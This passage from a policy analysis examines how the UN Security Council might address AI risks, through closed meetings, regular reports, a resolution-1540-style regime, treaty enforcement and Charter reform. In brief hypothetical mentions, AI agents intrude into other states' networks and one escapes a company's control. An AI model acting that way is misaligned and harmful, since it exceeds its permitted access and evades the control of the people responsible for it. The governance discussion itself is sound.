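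Nobody outside the five governments could check whether they were keeping such a promise. In January 2022 the five jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert. Even so, a public commitment would give officers and engineers in each country a reason to refuse a design that broke it.

### Closed meetings

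If an AI agent from one country damaged another country's systems, the two governments might talk more freely in private. Any Council member can raise such an incident under "any other business" without a public record or a new agenda item, as three members did over cyberattacks on Georgia.

An informal interactive dialogue goes further, because governments that are not on the Council can take part. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered the network of an Indian ministry, officials from both countries could answer members' questions in a closed room. China could explain what the company had told it, and India could be heard without accusing China of an attack. Security Council Report recommends this format for cyber incidents between states. Members have held one such dialogue on AI, although it was about the technology's uses in peacemaking.

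Companies may also be more open in private. In October 2021 Kenya and a UN office invited Facebook, TikTok and Twitter to a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech. The discussion of the companies' internal policies appears to have been franker than it would have been in public. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke publicly at the briefing in September 2026, so their investors could hear what they said. Members would probably learn more about failed safeguards from those companies' security engineers in a closed meeting.

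Most UN members are not invited to private meetings, and a company or government that makes a promise in one can deny it later. These meetings are better for finding out what happened than for getting a company or government to change what it does.

### Regular reports

At the 2025 debate, Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on how AI affects peace and security, and Somalia asked for regular assessments of new threats.

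The Council came close to a weaker version of this in October 2024. According to Security Council Report, early drafts of the presidential statement on science encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances, where appropriate, in reports on particular countries, and mentioned expert advice for the Council. Members agreed to call science important, but negotiators removed both passages, along with a promise to "anticipate" the effects of new science as well as take them into account.

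A resolution might have a better chance, since reluctant members could abstain. A modest draft would ask for an annual report, based on the scientific panel's work, on AI incidents that had affected relations between states. It would leave rules on AI to the Assembly. The United States might tolerate that if the text avoided the word "governance". But Russia vetoed the similarly modest climate draft in 2021 and could see an AI report as the start of a larger role for the Council.

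Under Article 99, the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027, could bring a dangerous AI incident to the Council without waiting for a request. Security Council Report proposes that the General Assembly ask the Secretary-General how it and the Council should share the work on cyber threats. The Assembly could ask the same about AI by majority vote.

Another proposal is for UN staff to compile the wording on technology that the Council has already agreed on, so that drafters can reuse it.

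### A resolution 1540 for AI

At the 2025 debate Morocco suggested a much more ambitious step. According to Security Council Report, Morocco proposed that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540's for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. Morocco did not publish a draft, but most of the duties in resolution 1540 could be applied to AI fairly directly.

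| Duty in resolution 1540 | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors that seek these weapons | Give no support to anyone who seeks AI for attacks that could kill large numbers of people | Few governments would object |
| Make it a crime for them to make, own or use the weapons | Make it a crime to build, steal or alter an AI model for such attacks | Proving what someone intended |
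| Guard dangerous materials and control exports | Protect the most capable models from theft and control their transfer | Companies hold the models, and copies are easy to hide |
| Draw up lists of controlled items | Agree on tests that show which models are dangerous | No agreed tests exist |
| Report to a committee | Report on laws, responsible authorities and serious incidents | Companies want to keep secrets |

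The term "non-State actor" covers companies as well as terrorists, so a literal copy of resolution 1540 would treat OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek much like a private laboratory with a stock of nerve gas. Governments could solve this by authorising the developers they trust, just as they license chemical firms. But a worldwide duty to authorise frontier developers would amount to the licensing that Bengio wants, and the United States is very unlikely to accept that from the UN.

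Downloadable models raise an even harder problem. If a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, a duty to keep it from non-state actors would bar any company from publishing it. The duty could apply only to future models. It would fall most heavily on Chinese developers of open models, and on smaller countries that rely on free models because they cannot build their own.

The United States wrote the first draft of resolution 1540, and it could support a resolution about terrorists today. But it would probably veto compulsory licensing or any new body with power over American companies.

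China's position is also divided. On 24 November 2026 its ambassador told the Council that states must stop terrorist and extremist groups from using new technology and must always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In the same speech he opposed "technological barriers". China would probably accept a duty to punish terrorists, but it would suspect that export controls on AI models were an American attempt to make the whole world enforce American restrictions.

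Russia has voted for many resolutions on terrorism, including some on drones, but it insists that each state decide for itself how to control AI. It might abstain on a narrow text. France and the United Kingdom would be the most likely sponsors.

A resolution limited to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction therefore has a fair chance of passing, but it would add little to resolution 1540. That resolution may already cover some AI models, because the materials that states must guard under it include technology "included on national control lists" that someone could use to design or make the weapons. If a government put a dangerous model on its list, it could argue that its existing duty to guard such technology covered the model. The resolution 1540 committee could encourage states to list such models without any new resolution, if all its members agreed.

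The United States or China would probably veto the broader versions. A draft between the narrow and broad versions would add just two duties. Every government with frontier developers on its territory would have to make them protect unreleased models from theft and promptly report serious incidents to the governments of affected countries. The draft would not require a licence to build a model or stop a company from publishing one. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear the theft of their companies' best systems, and each would want to hear quickly about an accident in the other country. This version is the one most worth trying to negotiate, though American diplomats might still call it a first step towards global governance.

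Countries outside the Council would again object that it was making law for them. The sponsors could partly answer this objection by having the duties expire when a treaty on the same subject entered into force. The duties would then last until the wider membership had finished its own rules, and no permanent member could end them early by vetoing a renewal.

An AI committee could check compliance mostly by comparing countries' laws, as the committee for resolution 1540 does. Laws are public, and most countries' reports would be short because they have no frontier developer. But the committee would learn little from these laws about whether a company in California or Hangzhou guards its models well.

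Prompt reporting is easier to check than security. The resolution could give companies 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, the same limit that EU law sets for telling regulators about breaches of personal data. In the Australian case, OpenAI emailed the agency four weeks or more after its own record of the breach, and that gap would have been enough to show a violation. The rule would be weaker against a company that hid its records or never noticed what its agent had done.

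To check that models are secure, the committee would need something like a signed report from independent auditors, because it could not inspect a company's servers itself and governments would resist giving foreigners details of their defences. Large data centres are hard to hide, since they use a great deal of electricity and show up in satellite images. If a country had several of them but reported no developers, the committee could ask it why. Chips that made it possible to prove how their owners had used them would help much more, if they are ever built.

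Like the committee for resolution 1540, an AI committee could not punish anyone. The main benefit would be a common legal minimum. A developer could not escape the rules by moving to a country that had none, and a victim's government could cite a legal duty when it complained.

### Enforcing an AI treaty

In his November speech, Guterres said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua. If governments took the same approach to frontier AI, they might create an international agency with inspectors. This would need a treaty, which could allow the agency to refer serious violations to the Council, as the IAEA's board does with nuclear cases.

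The Council could receive such a report without a vote, but it would need a resolution to impose penalties. A report on an American or Chinese violation would therefore bring embarrassment but no sanctions.

The treaty could include a device like the Iran snapback to try to avoid this, so that agreed penalties would begin unless the Council voted to stop them. But Iran had no veto, whereas the United States and China would have to accept in advance that they could not block penalties against themselves, which neither has ever done in the Council.

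A draft treaty published in November 2025 would bypass the Security Council and leave enforcement to its own council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and would track AI chips to check compliance.

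A separate council would have advantages. Its founders could choose the members and voting rules, so they could give seats to South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply the chip industry. It would also have its own technical staff. A government with no large AI industry, such as Russia's, could not block a decision merely because it held a permanent seat on the Security Council.

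But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the country that most needs restraining may be one that stayed out. The Security Council can bind that country too, and under Article 103 its decisions prevail over other treaties. The new council could handle its own members and refer outsiders to the Security Council, where the United States and China would presumably vote the same way.

The difference matters most if a coalition wants to use force. Its members would not need the UN's permission to refuse to sell chips to a state outside the coalition. But their treaty could not make it lawful to bomb that state's data centre, because the UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A claim of self-defence would be weak against an AI project that had not yet harmed anyone, so the coalition would have to ask the Council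 for authorisation, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

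## Could the membership or the veto be changed?

Governments can change the Council's membership or the veto only by amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII* of the Charter, two thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment. Two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it.

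Each stage needs the support of 129 states, two thirds of the UN's 193 members rounded up. The Assembly's vote on an amendment is harder to win than an election to the Council, which needs only two thirds of the votes cast. Abstaining on an amendment or missing the vote has the same effect as voting no, so any 65 states can defeat an amendment by not supporting it. If all 54 African states withheld their support, the sponsors would need 129 of the remaining 139.

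A permanent member cannot veto the Assembly's vote on an amendment, but it can block the amendment afterwards by not ratifying it. In the United States, ratification would need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so even a president who wanted reform might not be able to secure it. UN members have completed three sets of amendments, and only the enlargement of 1963 to 1965 changed who sits on the Council. The others, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, enlarged the Economic and Social Council again and changed the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference.

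### Why a review conference offers no way round

Under Article 109, UN members can hold a conference to review the whole Charter, with one vote per state. Calling one requires 129 votes in the General Assembly and the votes of any nine Council members, so no permanent member can veto it. *Reviving Article 109*, by the world federalist campaign group WFM-IGP, presents this as a legal path out of the Council's paralysis. But as WFM-IGP acknowledges, any change the conference recommends still needs the same ratification as other amendments, so any permanent member could block it.

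The Charter's drafters made it easier to call a review conference at the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, by requiring only a simple majority there and the votes of any seven Council members. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that the Assembly decided that November to hold one "at an appropriate time", and that the Council agreed in December, although the Soviet Union voted against. No conference has taken place in the 71 years since. Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024.

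Ryan thinks the prospects for an amendment are bleak but still wants a conference, because it would give other states a formal place to set out their demands and put the five permanent members under public pressure to answer. This political case is reasonable, but the five have resisted similar pressure in the General Assembly for decades, and a conference would open every article of the Charter to dispute, including the ban on the use of force.

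Governments could avoid needing the consent of all five permanent members only by founding a new organisation, as they did when they replaced the League of Nations. It would bind only the states that joined, and it would start without any great power that refused.

### The enlargement plans

The table sets out the main plans. Most of the figures come from statements that the plans' backers made in January 2026 during the General Assembly's talks on Council reform, as recorded in an automatic transcript (United Nations, *General Assembly*).

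| Backers | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Size of Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four: Brazil, Germany, India and Japan | 6 (Africa 2, Asia-Pacific 2, Latin America and the Caribbean 1, Western group 1) | 4 or 5 | 25 or 26 |
| L.69, a group of developing countries | 6, divided in the same way | 6, including 1 for small island states | 27 |
| African Union | At least 2 for Africa | 2 more for Africa, making 5 | 26 in its 2005 draft |
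| Uniting for Consensus, led by Italy | None | Up to 12, some of them longer and renewable | Up to 27 |

Each member of the Group of Four wants a permanent seat, which would leave two for Africa. The 12 members of Uniting for Consensus, listed in Global Issues' *UN Charter* (2024), include several neighbours and rivals of those candidates, such as Italy, Pakistan, South Korea, Argentina and Mexico. Rivalry is plainly part of their motive, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that a country with a renewable seat of three to five years, unlike a permanent member, would have to answer to the Assembly for how it used the seat.

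The African Union's position dates from 2005, when it called for Africa to have five elected seats in total. The United Nations' *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*, a press release on the General Assembly's debate in November 2025, instead describes the five seats as additional to the present ones. Sierra Leone submitted a fuller African model on 20 April 2026 (Permanent Mission of Liberia to the UN, 2026).

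African governments would prefer to abolish the veto, but insist that new permanent members have it for as long as it exists. India agrees. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that India's ambassador, P. Harish, dismissed permanent seats without a veto as "second class". The Group of Four had earlier offered not to use the veto until a later review. If six new permanent members received the veto, 11 governments could block a resolution instead of five.

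In March 2026, Tareq AlBanai, the Kuwaiti ambassador who co-chaired the talks, described a possible compromise in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation* (AlBanai, 2026). The Council would gain six or seven seats that belonged to regions rather than countries. The Assembly would elect states to these seats for longer terms, with up to two re-elections, and the Council would have no more than about 22 members. States holding these seats would also have the veto, so governments that want fewer vetoes would be very hard to persuade.

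World leaders avoided most of these choices in the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024. They promised to redress the "historical injustice against Africa" as a priority, to treat Africa as a "special case", and to improve the representation of Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. They also agreed to discuss limits on the veto and asked the chairs of the talks to work towards a single "consolidated model". The pact sets no number of seats and leaves open whether any new seat should be permanent, so both camps can cite it.

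### What the permanent members want

France supports new permanent and elected seats and wants negotiations on a written text. It told the January meeting that the search for complete consensus leads nowhere. The United Kingdom has a similar position. In September 2024 its prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, backed permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and Africa. In November 2025 its representative again called for correcting Africa's under-representation.

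The United States has become more cautious. ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) notes that the American offer to support two permanent seats for Africa came from the previous administration, under Joe Biden. In January 2026 the American delegate was open to "modest reform" that kept the Council effective, and said new members must be able to carry the financial and other burdens. The United States opposed any expansion or limitation of the veto. It also objected to the suggestion that the Assembly comment on vetoes, although it had co-sponsored the 2022 resolution that requires a debate after each one.

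Russia wants a Council with membership in the low twenties, with new seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America and none for the Western or Eastern European groups. It insists that the five current permanent members keep all their rights. China also puts developing countries first, and told the January meeting that Japan was unqualified for a permanent seat. In October, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026), China's ambassador said rotating regional seats would be fairer than more seats of the existing kinds. Rotating seats would also spare China from accepting Japan or India as a fellow permanent member.

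Given these positions, the Group of Four's plan would fail even if it won 129 votes in the Assembly, because Russia would not ratify a seat for Germany and China would not ratify one for Japan. A plan limited to elected seats, like the one adopted in 1963, would have the best chance. But many African states would see it as rejecting their main demand, and it would be hard to reach 129 votes without them.

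### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The current negotiations began in 2009, after the Assembly shelved three rival plans in 2005. At the end of 2026 governments still had no draft to negotiate from. On 28 July the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session, a decision China welcomed, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026).

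In September the Group of Four's foreign ministers complained of 18 years without a concrete outcome. Milwaukee Sun's *G4 countries call for immediate UNSC reform* reports that they also objected to a "bridging proposal", which they thought ignored a clear majority for both kinds of new seat. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intended to lead the process himself, his spokesperson said in IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that further meetings were due in December and that first agreements might follow by the end of the year, though little in the public positions supports that hope.

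The governments disagree even about when to start drafting a text. China, Russia, the United States and Uniting for Consensus say members must first agree more widely. Harish called this use of consensus a "disguised, de facto veto", because the Assembly's 2008 decision on the talks asks only for the widest possible political acceptance. India is right that Article 108 does not require consensus. But even if 129 states adopted a text, it could not take effect unless China, Russia and the United States ratified it, so its sponsors would have to win those three over at some stage.

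### Pledges to limit the veto

Permanent members can also promise not to use the veto in certain cases, which needs no Charter amendment. France proposed this in 2013 and issued a declaration with Mexico in 2015. The declaration asks the five to refrain together from vetoes during mass atrocities, meaning genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. In the original French version, the promise would apply once at least 50 states had asked the Secretary-General to confirm that such crimes were happening. It made an exception where a permanent member's vital interests were at stake, which could cover most of the vetoes that matter.

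In October 2015, a group of smaller states that work on the Council's methods followed with a code of conduct that also covers elected members. States that join promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution meant to prevent or end mass atrocities. No one is appointed to decide which drafts are credible, so each government judges for itself.

| Pledge | States that have joined | Permanent members |
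|---|---|---|
| French-Mexican declaration | More than 100 | France |
| Code of conduct | More than 120 | France and the United Kingdom |

France and the United Kingdom stopped using their vetoes long ago, so the pledges change little for them. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither pledge, and in January the American delegate said the United States opposes the French-Mexican declaration.

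Even universal support for the pledges would rarely affect AI cases, because the pledges concern mass atrocities. They would not cover an AI agent escaping a company's control or a refusal to report an incident. They would cover a massacre that an army carried out using AI, but only as they would cover a massacre carried out by any other means.

Several governments at the January meeting, including Austria and the Benelux countries, wanted members to respect the long-ignored duty under Article 27 to abstain from Chapter VI votes on disputes to which they are parties. For example, if China brought a dispute with the United States over an American company's AI agent to the Council, the United States would have to abstain and so could not veto a Chapter VI resolution about it. But the Council could only recommend a settlement in such a resolution.

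### Would a reformed Council handle AI better?

Many governments outside the Council fear that a few rich countries will write the rules on AI for everyone. In the Council's 2025 debate, Algeria warned against Africa becoming a "lab rat" for testing technologies, the Stimson Center reported. Botswana's president, Duma Boko, told the Assembly in September 2026 that developing countries must help set the standards, and noted that they supply many of the minerals and energy resources behind the technology. The Council would hear those concerns more consistently if African countries had permanent seats.

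A larger Council would probably know more about AI too. The Group of Four's plan would bring in Japan, Germany and India, which all matter to the AI industry. It would do less for South Korea and the Netherlands, which would benefit more from the longer-term elected seats that Uniting for Consensus proposes. But the Council can get technical advice much more easily from its new expert group and the UN's scientific panel.

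None of the main reform plans would remove the American and Chinese vetoes, and some would add vetoes held by governments that doubt the Council's role. Brazil warned in 2023 against treating AI mainly as a security matter, and India voted against the draft resolution on climate in 2021. With a veto, either country could have blocked a broad resolution on AI even if the United States and China had agreed on it.

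More members would also make unanimous texts harder to adopt. Suppose each member had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a presidential statement, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be 46 per cent with 15 members and 26 per cent with 26. This is only an illustration, because real governments influence each other. Sanctions committees would face the same problem. Russia says it wants a small Council to avoid delay, and Slovenia, which has no veto to protect, has a similar worry. However, size is not the main cause of delay today. A quarrel between two permanent members caused most of the delay to the resolution on COVID-19.

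Supporters of reform reply that a quick decision achieves little if governments then ignore it. Portugal told the January meeting that an unrepresentative Council would keep struggling to command "confidence, compliance and authority". The argument applies directly to an AI resolution modelled on resolution 1540, which would depend on nearly 200 governments passing and enforcing laws. Officials are more likely to spend money and political effort on a duty that their region helped to write.

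The evidence for this is mixed. Most of the states that had still not reported under resolution 1540 by April 2006 were in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, which fits the argument, but many of them also had very few officials to write a report. Having a seat does not guarantee obedience either, since Russia broke the arms embargo on North Korea.

Legitimacy would therefore help most with duties that fall on many countries, such as making it a crime to use AI for mass killing, or inspecting data centres. It would help much less with the most capable unreleased models, because the two governments that matter most already have permanent seats. Reform would also come late, since ratification alone took 20 months in the 1960s and today's negotiators have not started on a text.

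In the meantime, Article 31 of the Charter lets the Council invite any UN member whose interests are "specially affected" to join a discussion without voting. If the Council were drafting controls on AI chips, it could include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and African mineral producers from the first meeting.
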